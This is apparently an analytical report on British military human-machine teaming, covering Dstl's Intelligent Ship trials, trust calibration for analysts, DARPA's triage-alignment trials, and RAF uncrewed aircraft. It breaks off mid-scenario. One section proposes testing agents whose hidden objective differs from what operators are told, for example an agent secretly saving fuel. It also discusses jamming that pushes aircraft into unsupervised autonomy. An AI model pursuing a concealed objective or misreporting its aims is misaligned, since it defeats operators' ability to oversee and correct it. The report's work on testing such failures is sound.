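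The two accounts also differ on trust. Tate and colleagues report a fall in operators' trust in the system. Cooke and Tate report a fall in "propensity to trust", which the questionnaire measured with general statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". An officer could become warier of automation in general without trusting this system less, or the other way round. Three of the conference paper's four authors worked for CGI or DIEM Analytics, which had built much of the system, so they had no obvious reason to make this result look worse.

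Lower trust may have been justified. The agents were prototypes of uneven quality, and operators' frustration and trust ratings for individual agents varied widely. Some agents had been adapted from software intended to run without an operator, with screens added afterwards. In the first two events, operators also kept asking one another aloud whether the system was doing what they had asked, because many automatic processes gave little or no confirmation. Tate and Cooke later noted that operators could not tell whether an agent had failed to find a course of action or was still calculating one. Trust should fall under these conditions, but judging whether it fell by the right amount would require a separate measure of how often the agents were right.

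### Comparisons that Dstl left out

DASA wanted Phase 2 to quantify the benefits of the approach and show an improvement on current ways of working, but the team decided not to compare the system with a present-day operations room. Tate and colleagues explain that serving officers have practised for years on existing equipment and would probably judge the agents by how well they reproduced it. The agents were also immature, some with less than two years of development, and a future ship might have different jobs and recruits from today's.

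These are good reasons not to expect a fair contest, particularly with such short training. But the decision also left Dstl unable to test DCDC's central claim. Phase 2 did not test the crew or the agents alone, so it could not show whether the team did better than either. The two conditions differed only in how the agents communicated. Dstl also published no measure of results, such as how many missiles got through, how long a decision took or whether the chosen course was a good one. Cooke and Tate recommended that later work rely more on measures of output.

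One agent, Blue Mirror, produced numerical results. DIEM Analytics created it by applying its enemy-prediction software to the Intelligent Ship itself, to forecast the ship's changes of course from what an opponent could see. Its accuracy ranged from 50 per cent when predicting the new heading to within a 10-degree sector to 90 per cent for a 40-degree sector. This was better than simple methods such as assuming that the ship would do what it had done most often before.

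DCDC counted predictability among the things that make people trust a machine, but Blue Mirror shows that a ship its own crew can anticipate may also be easier for an enemy to anticipate. The finding is limited to navigation, where following the collision rules makes any ship fairly predictable, and a captain in wartime might well ignore those rules. Because the crew can see the agents' reasons and the enemy cannot, agents could in principle be predictable to their operators but surprising to everyone else, although nobody tested this.

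### Phase 3: starting with the people

At a meeting for potential bidders in March 2023, someone asked whether the first two phases had no strong conclusion because the project "was a mess". The reply in DASA's *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* (2023) was that much of the project had been "designed by accident and opportunity". Officials repeated the exchange in the formal competition document, with "competition" in place of "accident".

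Dstl invited companies to propose agents, chose the best proposals, and built a system from the agents it bought. The officers kept their existing jobs and were given the agents that seemed closest to those jobs. Nobody analysed which tasks should go to people and which to machines, or how many people the ship needed. In DASA's *The Intelligent Ship* (2023), officials accepted that the operators had been "effectively overlaid onto the system". This is close to the leftover approach that the Ministry of Defence rejects in JCN 1/18. DASA had asked for attention to the human operators from the start, but the funding method made this approach hard to avoid because no one could design the jobs before knowing which agents would be chosen.

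Phase 3 therefore covered less of the ship and began with the team. DASA suggested air defence, asked bidders to work out the number of people, their roles and the information they needed, and allowed them to ignore current ranks. It also wanted scenarios with more conflict between agents, to show the need for arbitration. Such scenarios are a sensible way to test an arbitrator, but they can't show how often conflicts would occur at sea.

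Tate and Cooke's 2024 paper describes the results mainly as designs and lessons. The team proposed an air defence crew organised around the steps of the task, and developed a framework with three levels of automation, in which the machine acts by itself, shares the work with the operator, or only supports a human decision. The right level depends on the time available and on how risky and complex the decision is. To try this out, the team looked for "hot-spots" in an example attack, moments when speed or complexity would put the most pressure on the crew.

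If the level of autonomy changes during a fight, operators may not know which level is in force, as happened when a Patriot launcher shot down an F-18 in 2003. Tate and Cooke compare this danger to that of driver assistance in cars, and want a clear policy on when levels may change and who is responsible at each.

The team concluded that one arbitrator would not be enough. For example, a navigation arbitrator might choose between two route planners and pass its choice to a higher-level arbitrator that also considers the available power. The team compared fixed rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods (which update a prior estimate as evidence arrives) according to how quickly each decision has to be made and how fully it must be explainable. Rules that experts write in advance are easy to inspect but cover only situations the experts anticipated. Reinforcement learning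 can find solutions nobody specified, but it is harder to explain.

The team also proposed a "HAT manager" (for human-autonomy team), software that would distribute tasks between people and agents, help people stay aware and in control, apply ethical limits, and help operators trust each agent the right amount. This responds to problems in Phase 2, when the agents had no single source for the mission's priorities. A program that assigns officers their tasks and advises them how far to trust other programs would have great influence over the team, so it would need stronger evidence of reliability than any agent it manages. It would also move the ship some way towards the machine-led teams that Sparrow and Henschke describe, even if an officer formally remained in command.

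DASA had asked the winning team to evaluate performance, usability and trust with human operators. Tate and Cooke report no scores, participant numbers or comparisons with Phase 2, so the published record does not show whether designing around people helped. They also say future ships may have no manual fallback after damage, because it would be too complex or costly or because too few people would be aboard. People would then be unable to take over, and much of the case for having a human in the team depends on that ability.

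The paper mentions no Royal Navy ship or programme using the network or its agents. DASA had expected the work to inform the navy's projected Type 83 Future Air Dominance System, as Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2* reported, and to contribute to Dstl's guides on designing human-autonomy teams. The engineering company BMT had already drawn on its Phase 1 study of how automation affects ship design in its own work on highly autonomous warships. Dstl was also converting Command Lab into a Maritime Experimentation Laboratory. Tate and Cooke describe the programme as the start of a longer journey, with work still to be done on how a navy would test, validate and update such a system over its life.

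### Agents that are wrong, deceived or pursuing another aim

Intelligent Ship provided good evidence that different companies' agents can share a network and that officers can operate them, but very little evidence that the agents deserved trust. Five runs can reveal faults in a display, but they are too few to establish the reliability of a system that has to defend a ship. Even if all five final runs had gone perfectly, testers could have been 95 per cent confident only that the rate of serious failure was below about 45 per cent.

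The agents undoubtedly made mistakes, as prototypes do, and Cooke and Tate mention that suppliers were available to introduce faults or events during the runs. They report no comparison between an agent that worked and one that was wrong without the officers knowing, but they recommend making key components fail in later phases. Without knowing when the agents were wrong, Dstl could not measure whether the officers caught errors or overruled good advice.

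The published accounts also do not include a condition in which the enemy deceived an agent. The agents worked on clean simulated data, and Tate and Cooke confirmed in 2024 that the experiments had still not used realistic data. An enemy could try to feed the ship false tracks or a false position, and the error would reach every agent that used the network. Ships rarely face serious threats, so developers have few real attacks from which an agent could learn to recognise deception.

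The agents' aims differed slightly. TacNav optimised for safety, SYCOIEA for defence, and ACE for whichever of its modes was selected. The designers had chosen these differences and could see them. But the network had no mission manager, so some agents inferred the ship's priorities from the captain's aim or the state of the damage, and two agents could have worked from different priorities. The suppliers raised this as a concern. No experiment included an agent whose real objective differed from the one its operators believed it had.

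Dstl could easily have created such a condition. It could have set ACE to save fuel, told the marine engineering officer that ACE was keeping as much power available as possible, and recorded how long he took to notice during an attack. In other runs, it could have made IBIS halve its estimates of repair times, or given every agent the same false position over the network. Repeating each fault with the agents linked and unlinked would show whether the time officers save by letting agents exchange information directly outweighs the errors they miss as a result.

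## Trials of trust with intelligence analysts and military medics

Dstl collected officers' trust ratings in its warship trials but published no figure for how often the agents were right. Much research on human-machine teams has the same gap, because a trust questionnaire takes minutes, while measuring a program's accuracy requires a large set of cases with known answers.

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a short guide for people introducing AI to analysts, sorts the usual measures into four kinds:

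- **Performance:** whether the answer is right, and how fast analysts work.
- **Behaviour:** which words analysts use, and what proportion of them has intelligence value.
- **Physiology:** heart rate, and changes in heat and electricity at the skin.
- **Subjective experience:** how demanding the task feels, how frustrating the system is to use, and whether analysts trust it.

Only the performance measures depend on whether the machine is right, and they combine its work with the analyst's. Dstl says there are separate methods for assessing the technology alone. It also funded *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a study of speed, accuracy and trust in human-AI teams that involves a brain-computer interface. Dstl's restrictions keep the study's data private, but other researchers can request access.

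Operators' trust is worth measuring because people don't use systems they distrust. Dstl says that systems worth millions of pounds sit unused in cupboards around the world because people don't trust them. But a high trust score is evidence of a system's trustworthiness only if operators can tell good advice from bad.

### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Few systems are equally reliable in every situation, so an operator's trust has to vary from case to case to stay calibrated. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the Tornado, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a machine-learning aid used in hospitals, the Targeted Real-time Warning System. It improved clinical decisions, but clinicians had little trust in it because it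 did not explain its warnings.

An example with invented numbers shows how an average can hide bad calibration. An adviser answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle is hostile. It is right in 90 per cent of routine cases but only 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, which is no better than chance. The operator accepts 95 per cent of its advice in both kinds of case and rejects the rest at random.

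| Per 1,000 cases | Routine | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice given | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 95 | 475 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 45 | 25 |
| Total errors | 140 | 500 |

The operator behaves the same way in both columns, so the acceptance rate would not reveal the problem, and a trust questionnaire probably would not either. Suppose the operator alone would be right 70 per cent of the time in both kinds of case. In an exercise where nine cases in ten are routine, the pair would be right about 82 per cent of the time, and the adviser would look like a clear success. In a war where half the cases are unfamiliar, the pair would be right 68 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the operator alone.

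A calibrated operator would accept all the routine advice and decide the unfamiliar cases alone, and so be right 88 per cent of the time in the exercise and 80 per cent in the war. To do this, the operator needs a way of recognising the unfamiliar cases. Accepting 90 per cent of the advice from an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time is not calibration, because rejecting one routine answer in ten at random would produce 180 errors per 1,000 instead of 100.

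### What analysts need before they rely on a machine

Operators usually learn which cases a machine handles badly by finding out later whether they or the machine were right, but intelligence analysts often never find out. Dstl separates puzzles from mysteries. Where the enemy will attack is a puzzle, because analysts can look for tanks and radio transmissions, and events will eventually confirm or refute their answer. A country's foreign policy in ten years' time is a mystery, and analysts can only make predictions about it. Testers can count a program's errors on puzzles, but for many mysteries they have no known answer to compare with the program's.

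Dstl's scientists ran controlled experiments with analysts, but the experiments were less helpful than they had hoped. The scientists rarely knew what would have happened if an analyst had decided differently, and so few military staff were free to take part that the samples were often too small for statistical significance. The guide therefore recommends adding workplace methods: interviews, analysis of each task, a workload questionnaire before and after the AI arrives, and trials with users' real problems. The journal paper *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) makes a similar case against the "rationalistic" methods that defence often uses when it adopts AI.

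Workplace methods can reveal that a program interrupts analysts or answers the wrong question, which researchers might miss in a laboratory. They provide much weaker evidence that its answers are correct. Dstl accepts users' accounts of how well a system works, even when those users misjudge their own performance, because it considers their experience relevant. That experience is relevant to workload and frustration, but an analyst who accepts bad advice without noticing will also report a good experience.

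Analysts often compare a system's answers with those from other sources, which teaches them about the system as well as the subject they are analysing. This is about as close as they can get to testing the system during ordinary work. It works only if the other sources are independent and the analysts have time, and Dstl warns that checking an opaque system uses up some of the time the AI saves.

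The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied intelligence analysts' use of machine learning in 2022 through its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers consulted people involved in intelligence work and thought machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data. But they found that analysts' use of its output depends heavily on context, so whoever installs a system needs to understand analysts' working conditions. Explanations of machine learning also tended to be mathematical, and the researchers wanted them tailored to each person's expertise. The institute followed this with *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a study by Hughes, Carter and colleagues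 with a foreword by the head of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee.

An explanation that suits the analyst makes a system easier to question, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), which draws on interviews with defence analysts, sets a more demanding requirement that users should be able to inspect and verify a system's goals and constraints. An analyst could then check, for example, whether the system ranks reports by urgency or by resemblance to reports that analysts opened in the past. Such inspection would be hard to provide for a program that learned its ranking from examples and has no written goals.

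*Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) presents AI methods that help analysts weigh competing explanations of conflicting evidence. The Ministry of Defence and the US Army funded the work, and experts evaluated the methods. Their output is easier to inspect than a neural network's score because an analyst can follow the arguments for and against each hypothesis line by line.

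The current British project is AiTASHA (AI Intelligence Triage and Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis), led by Richard Walters of the Alan Turing Institute with four universities as partners. According to Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, it began at a week-long meeting organised by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of science. Sixty academics, government scientists and people with defence and security problems devised projects there. AiTASHA was one of two that won funding, and it has £1.25m over two years.

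The software will recommend which existing data an analyst should read first and which new data would be most useful to collect. Walters wants it to be explainable and defensible, and to complement analysts instead of replacing them. He expects it to help them make assessments faster and with more confidence. Greater confidence would not necessarily mean better assessments, since an analyst may well become more confident after reading only the reports that the software selected.

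Triage software also makes mistakes that its users are unlikely to notice. Analysts who read a useless report at the top of the list will see that it was ranked too high, but they may never open a vital report at the bottom. Project staff could look for such reports by having analysts read a random sample from the bottom, but the sample would have to be large. If 900 unread reports included nine important ones, a random sample of 50 would miss all nine about 60 per cent of the time.

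### Choosing an AI by its priorities

In the Moment, a DARPA research programme that began in 2022, studies decisions that have no right answer, even in hindsight. Its main example is triage, in which a medic with too many casualties must decide whom to treat first, and two experienced medics may choose differently without either being wrong. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to an algorithm. He writes that autonomous systems are usually judged by technical measures such as error rate, whereas In the Moment looks at human characteristics such as values and tolerance of risk. The programme aims to produce an "alignment score" between a person and an algorithm to help establish appropriate trust.

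Alignment here means resemblance to one person's priorities. In other AI research, the word usually means that a system pursues what its designers or users intend, which is broader and harder to achieve.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the companies that built the software, describes how an aligned decider works. Researchers first measure a person's attributes by giving them dilemmas. A large language model, guided by a few worked examples, then rates how strongly each option in a new dilemma reflects each attribute. The software uses ordinary arithmetic to select the option whose ratings are closest to the person's scores. To take an invented example, suppose a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 for putting victims before attackers. If treating the victim first rates 0.9 and treating the attacker first rates 0.1, the software chooses to treat the victim first,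 because 0.9 is closer to 0.8.

The language model never chooses directly, so an engineer can see which rating led to a decision, although the rating itself is still the model's judgement. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), an early dataset for the programme, labels which answers to its dilemmas reflect more or less of an attribute. Its developers chose six attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025), a later software tool, lists them as protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism.

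The researchers had good reasons for this design. Error rates cannot rank deciders when experts disagree about the right answer, so people need another way to choose. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, add that some decisions must be made within seconds, and waiting for a person would take too long. To illustrate the strain on medical staff, they cite the 2017 Las Vegas concert shooting, after which one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. If medics must hand over some decisions, they might reasonably prefer a decider that shares their priorities, as they would when choosing a deputy.

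DARPA (2022) also planned to hide the source of each decision. Triage professionals would compare responses from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm without information about the human attributes, and a human professional, and choose which one they would delegate to. Hiding the source removes the effect of people's general feelings about machines, which can be strong and varied. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and other work in which people delegated more readily to a machine because they saw it as having no intentions of its own.

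### The British trials of October 2025

Dstl used DARPA's equipment and methods for trials with British medics at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. ParaData, a website on the history of Britain's airborne forces, names 16 Medical Regiment as taking part. The trials measured four attributes, which Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains roughly as follows:

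- **Merit focus:** whether the medic would treat an injured victim before the attacker.
- **Affiliation focus:** whether the medic would favour a casualty from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable.
- **Quality of life:** how much weight the medic gives to the life a casualty could expect after treatment.
- **Quantity of life:** how much weight the medic gives to how long a casualty could expect to live.

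The medics worked through written scenarios on a computer and then simulated mass-casualty incidents in virtual reality. Researchers used the medics' answers to set up an AI that imitated the thinking of a "lead medic" whose attributes either matched the participant's or did not. Each participant reviewed the lead medic's responses and decided whether to trust them enough to delegate. The researchers revealed that the lead medic was an AI only after the exercise.

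The concealment helped Dstl isolate the effect of matching, but it limits what the results can predict. A medic in the field will know that the decision-maker is an AI and may know its record of errors. Participants thought they were judging a colleague, so they probably assumed the competence that a lead medic's training guarantees.

Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results or the number of participants. It expects the findings to inform its research on human-AI teams, and hopes that medics who delegate with more confidence will treat larger groups of casualties faster.

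### Results from the American trials

The most complete military results come from an American study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. The four attributes were merit focus and affiliation focus, which were also used in Britain, how far medics put their own safety first, and whether they would leave a patient to search for more casualties.

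Participants rated their trust in several deciders, and they tended to place more trust in those whose choices were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the dilemmas involved one attribute and 0.23 when they involved several. Both correlations are statistically significant, but each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Much of the rest may reflect how trusting each medic generally was.

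When participants had to choose between an aligned AI and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This result is much more striking than the other finding, but the two are compatible, because a side-by-side choice removes the differences between generous and sceptical raters. Kitware gives the programme's target for its second phase as raising this preference from 60 to 85 per cent, so the software met DARPA's target. But a forced choice between two AIs doesn't measure willingness to delegate, because a medic who would rather keep every decision still has to pick one.

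Two of the eight researchers work for Kitware, which built some of the deciders, so independent replication would be useful. The British trials could provide some if Dstl publishes the results. The American finding is the title of a 2025 journal paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*.

Smith and colleagues had tested a similar idea on 263 civilians without medical training, chosen to show how trust forms without expertise. Participants made triage decisions and then evaluated an AI's decisions, with an explanation displayed, available at the press of a button, or not provided. When the AI agreed with them, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Removing the explanations seemed to lower trust, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.10). Explanations made the most difference to people who already agreed with the AI, so the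 researchers concluded that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it.

That finding is a concern for anyone using explanations to prevent over-reliance on AI. A useful explanation would lower users' trust when the reasoning is bad, even if they like the conclusion. In this pilot, explanations seem mainly to have strengthened participants' confidence in an AI that agreed with them, and they had no medical knowledge to judge it by.

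### What resemblance leaves out

McVay and colleagues describe the programme's aim as AI "beyond competence", which takes competence for granted. Real triage mixes questions that depend partly on values, such as whether to treat an attacker first, with questions of fact, such as whether he is bleeding internally. One hypothetical decider might share a medic's priorities in 95 per cent of dilemmas but miss internal bleeding in one casualty out of five, while another might share them in 60 per cent and miss it in one out of 50. The medic would prefer the first in written dilemmas that state every injury, but more of her patients would probably survive with the second.

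According to *SDMPH 10-year Anniversary Conference Modified Delphi Study*, DARPA did plan to assess how people's perceptions of an algorithm's competence affect delegation, but perceived competence is again measured in the operator. A better trial would vary both how closely each decider resembles the medic and how accurate it is, use casualties whose true condition the researchers know, and measure how much accuracy medics would give up for agreement. McVay and colleagues report no such test.

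The stability of both human and machine priorities also matters. McVay and colleagues found that attributes measured in written dilemmas predicted whom medics treated and evacuated first in virtual reality, so the scores seem to reflect more than a passing mood. A medic's priorities may still change after two days without sleep or the loss of a friend. Aligned deciders kept their advantage across language models from different developers, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that a decider will rate options consistently in a kind of incident that its examples never covered.

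Two deciders can also make the same choice for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separated choices from reasons by using three advisers built for each participant. One matched both the decision that the person's values favour and the reasons behind it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants then chose which adviser they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. This matters for medics because a decider that makes the same choices as they do for different reasons will probably diverge from them in a new situation, much as the river aircraft that had learned to report tractors would.

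*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI that mirrors human reasoning, uses the stricter standard of how a person would want to decide with enough time and information. In the Moment bases its scores on what medics choose in dilemmas. A medic who favours her own unit under pressure might later regret it, and an AI decision-maker built from her choices would repeat that decision.

There is good evidence that a machine should understand its partner. In an experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), 38 people played risky pursuit games with a robot that had either a correct or an incorrect model of their attitude to risk. With the incorrect model, the teams scored lower and people's trust in the robot declined. The robot needed only to predict its partner, not to share their attitude to risk, and a teammate that recognises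 recklessness without being reckless may be more useful.

Matching also works against the original case for teams, which depends on people and machines having different strengths. If an AI shares a medic's blind spots, she will find its mistakes sensible because she would have made them herself. Still, In the Moment aims to extend a medic's judgement to more patients than she can reach, which is worth doing even if the judgement gets no better. It is less clear that the judgement would be her own, because the trials match the AI to the person delegating, while Dstl hopes the principles of "an experienced medic" will guide practitioners. A newly qualified medic given an AI modelled on a senior one might mistakenly trust it less.

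Some of a medic's priorities should not be copied. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment. That rule may not settle who goes first when injuries are comparable, but a medic who treats comrades before more seriously hurt prisoners is breaking it. A program that reproduced her preference would break it every time. An army could set limits that apply regardless of the medic's scores, such as never ranking a casualty by affiliation.

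DARPA's *When should machines decide* describes the agency's ambition as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The American results are reasonable evidence of willingness. Whether medics would be foolish to trust the decider depends on its medical accuracy and its behaviour in unfamiliar incidents, which a resemblance score does not measure. The second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, makes the question more pressing because it is meant to enable delegation with the human off the loop. It also extends the method to cyber security, where a program has to balance keeping a network secret against keeping it running, and a skilled attacker could learn the defender's priorities and exploit them.

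## The RAF's uncrewed aircraft, from Project Mosquito to the Global Combat Air Programme

A fighter pilot who sends an uncrewed aircraft 40 miles ahead sees only what it transmits, and an enemy will try to block the transmission. The RAF has pursued such aircraft for about a decade. It cancelled one, Project Mosquito, before it flew, brought a much slower one into service, and has now begun a programme to develop another fast uncrewed jet.

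### Project Mosquito

Project Mosquito grew out of the Lightweight Affordable Novel Combat Aircraft research programme, begun in 2015 (Aerospace Testing International, *UK government axes Mosquito teaming UAV development program*). In January 2021 the Ministry of Defence awarded Spirit AeroSystems in Belfast £30m to design and build a prototype "loyal wingman" (Jennings, 2021). The aircraft had to fly at high speed beside Typhoon and F-35 fighters and carry missiles, surveillance sensors and electronic warfare equipment, which jams or deceives enemy radars. Northrop Grumman's British arm was one of the partners. The first flight was planned for 2023 (Shephard Media, *RCO defends Project Mosquito cancellation, claiming investment stopped making sense*, 2022).

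The RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office ended Project Mosquito on 24 June 2022. The office said it did so because the RAF could gain the same capabilities by other means, a conclusion based partly on its own analysis and experiments (Jennings, 2022). Mosquito had by then reached critical design review, when engineers check a complete design before anyone builds it. AIN's *RAF Will Offer New Contracts For Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2022) reports that the RAF now wanted smaller and possibly cheaper aircraft. The industrial partners agreed to the decision, according to BBC News' *Ministry of Defence*.

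AIN's *UK Cancels Mosquito Loyal Wingman Demonstrator Program* (2022) reported that Air Commodore Jez Holmes, who ran the Rapid Capabilities Office, said the RAF had learned a great deal from Mosquito and other experiments. Airforce Technology called the cancellation another milestone in Britain's "journey of innovation and abandonment". Holmes had a point, since engineers learn from designing an aircraft and building it would have cost much more. Whether the criticism is fair depends on whether the RAF still needed a fast, armed uncrewed jet, and in 2026 the Ministry decided that it did.

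### Aircraft the RAF can afford to lose

In March 2024 the RAF adopted a new name, "autonomous collaborative platforms", for uncrewed aircraft that show autonomous behaviour and work with other equipment. Neumann (2024), in *UK disposable frontline drones set for 2025 deployment*, links the change to the lessons of Mosquito. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* sorts the aircraft by how acceptable it would be to lose them:

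| Tier | Expected life | Effect of losing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, disposable | One mission or very few | The RAF plans for the loss |
| 2, attritable | Should survive the mission | Acceptable, with no change to how the RAF fights |
| 3, survivable | Comparable to a crewed aircraft | Significant change to how the RAF fights |

The RAF wanted Tier 1 aircraft in service by the end of 2024 and Tier 2 aircraft to be a critical part of its combat force by 2030. It wanted these aircraft to work seamlessly with its next fighter by 2035.

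It argues that the RAF keeps improving its best jets so that they survive, which makes each one more expensive and therefore harder to risk. Cheaper uncrewed aircraft could take on dangerous jobs, such as jamming radars, acting as decoys or relaying data out of defended airspace. Early analysis suggested that the main benefit of the larger Tier 2 aircraft might be greater numbers rather than any particular autonomous ability.

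The strategy is much weaker on trust. Its glossary uses a dictionary definition, "Firm belief in someone or something", which doesn't involve evidence. The RAF also warned that certification might limit all training with the aircraft to simulators. Pilots would then first fly alongside the real aircraft in war, and their trust would be based only on simulation.

### StormShroud

The first aircraft to enter service under the strategy was StormShroud, a small propeller-driven drone made by Tekever that carries a Leonardo radar jammer. FlightGlobal reported an initial order for 24 and a minimum deployable capability on 1 April 2025, three months after the Tier 1 deadline. The RAF gave it to 216 Squadron, which had re-formed as a drone unit in 2020 but had completed no drone testing or evaluation by 2024, according to The Aviationist's *UK Reveals StormShroud Electronic Warfare Drone* (2025).

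StormShroud is too slow to do Mosquito's job. The Royal Air Force's *StormShroud Takes Flight* gives its cruising speed as 46 knots. At that speed it would need almost 80 minutes to cover 60 nautical miles, which a fighter at 480 knots would cover in less than eight. Its operators must therefore send it out long before the fighters, and a strong headwind could almost stop it. It has to be in position when the jets arrive, so most of the teamwork happens in planning.

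That teamwork is mainly between people. *600 Squadron support StormShroud* (londonbridge.online, 2026) describes small teams launching the aircraft by catapult and reservists helping with liaison to the Typhoon and F-35 squadrons. The most autonomous part may be the jammer, which, according to Shephard Media's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences*, detects radars, assesses the threat and chooses a countermeasure. Choosing a jamming technique is a good task to delegate, because it has to happen faster than a person can react and a wrong choice is unlikely to kill anyone directly.

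The squadron first flew StormShroud in service in June 2025, over a range at RAF Spadeadam in Cumbria, and flew several at once on Salisbury Plain that December. The RAF's account of these trials includes no flight with a fighter and no result against a radar, and work on "advanced autonomy" has only begun, according to the same account. The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* nonetheless promised RAF jets "made invisible from enemy detection with new drones". Jamming can temporarily hide aircraft from a radar or confuse its picture, but it also alerts the enemy to their approach.

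### The programmes in late 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Investment Plan allots £8.6bn over four years to the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a stealth fighter that the British call Tempest. The £300m for uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft is about 3.5 per cent of that sum. The US Air Force has asked for $996.5m to buy such aircraft in the 2027 financial year alone.

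The timetable has slipped. Mosquito was to fly in 2023, and the 2024 strategy envisaged a working Tier 2 force by 2030. The Ministry now aims to have a concept demonstrator flying "by at least 2030". But Aviation Week's *RAF Boss Speeds CCA Plan, Details Combat Fleet Ambition* (2026) reported in July that the head of the RAF wants to field an operational capability before the end of the decade. The Ministry plans to give every combat air squadron some autonomous capability from 2030 to 2035.

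BAE Systems has offered a candidate, Brontanax (Aviation Week, *BAE Unveils Brontanax CCA To Support UK RAF's Sixth-Generation Ambitions*, 2026). An American aircraft will probably operate with British forces first. The Royal Navy plans to fly Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue from one of its carriers in 2027 (Chapman, *Royal Navy to fly Northrop's Talon Blue CCA from carrier in 2027*, 2026). Northrop's British arm was a partner in Mosquito, so the company is returning to much the same idea five years after that project was cancelled.

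GCAP is still at the design stage. The UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract* reports that on 3 July 2026 the three countries awarded Edgewing £4.6bn to establish the fighter's key requirements and test the design. Edgewing is a joint venture of BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese partner. The fighter should enter service in 2035. *Britain, Italy and Japan Allocate £4.6 Billion for a Sixth-Generation Fighter*, from the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua (2026), adds that the contract runs for 18 months and the partners have not announced how the fighter will control its uncrewed companions. Edgewing may have to settle much of that before the contract ends, because it affects the cockpit, the aerials and possibly the number of crew.

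### What the pilot needs from the uncrewed aircraft

**Tasking by intent.** In October 2026 an American F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, with broad tactical commands, which the jet's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the US Air Force did not disclose the commands. A useful broad command needs an area, an aim, a time limit and some prohibitions, such as "search this box for air defence radars until 20.10, and stay above 20,000 feet". The software chooses the route, but it has to report whether it accepts the task and which part it cannot do. Otherwise the pilot, like the naval officers in Intelligent Ship, cannot tell whether the software has failed or is still calculating.

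The aircraft may fly many miles apart, each transmitting its position and planned path. Collision avoidance has to run on board each aircraft, because the link may fail when they are close together.

A pilot can locate a radar more accurately by spreading the formation, provided that the aircraft can still exchange data. A passive sensor can measure a radar's direction from a single reading, but not its range. Two aircraft 20 miles apart can each take a bearing, and the radar lies where the lines cross. If the radar is 60 miles away, an error of one degree in one bearing moves the estimated position by about three miles. With the aircraft 40 miles apart, the same error moves it by less than two.

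A jammer cuts the data link between a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft when its signal drowns out the pilot's at the aircraft's receiver. Both signals weaken with the square of distance. If the jammer is 60 miles straight ahead of the pilot, its signal is 100 times as strong relative to hers at an uncrewed aircraft 40 miles ahead of her as at one 10 miles ahead. Narrow radio beams, rapid changes of frequency and relay aircraft all help. But the Ministry wants Collaborative Combat Aircraft to "push far ahead" of crewed ones, where they are most likely to lose contact.

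An attack involves identifying the target, authorising the strike and releasing the missile, and these steps can take place in different aircraft, as in the Ghost Bat trial. Splitting them requires a working link at the moment of decision. The RAF asks in its strategy for automatic target recognition on board, tasks done "without continuous human control" and aircraft that can operate while disconnected, but it does not say who authorises the use of a weapon. The Ministry's 2022 policy requires human involvement suited to the weapon and its use, which seems to allow authorisation in advance.

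The strategy's glossary defines "conditional autonomy" as a person selecting actions and supervising the machine as it carries them out, while a "highly autonomous" system makes its own decisions in conditions that a person has specified. An aircraft that keeps working after its link fails moves from the first level to the second. DCDC had imagined commanders varying a machine's autonomy to suit the risk, but an enemy can cause this increase by jamming the link when the risk is highest.

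### A mission under jamming

This mission and its numbers are invented. A Typhoon pilot leads two uncrewed jets, one with sensors and one with two missiles, against a mobile air defence battery that threatens a bombing raid due at 20.30.

1. **20.00:** The pilot orders the sensor jet to search a box 15 miles square, with the armed jet behind it.
2. **20.06:** The two jets detect a radar of the right type and work out its position from crossed bearings.
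3. **20.08:** She sees open farmland on her map and tells the armed jet to prepare an attack. She does not authorise it, because headquarters is still checking for friendly troops.
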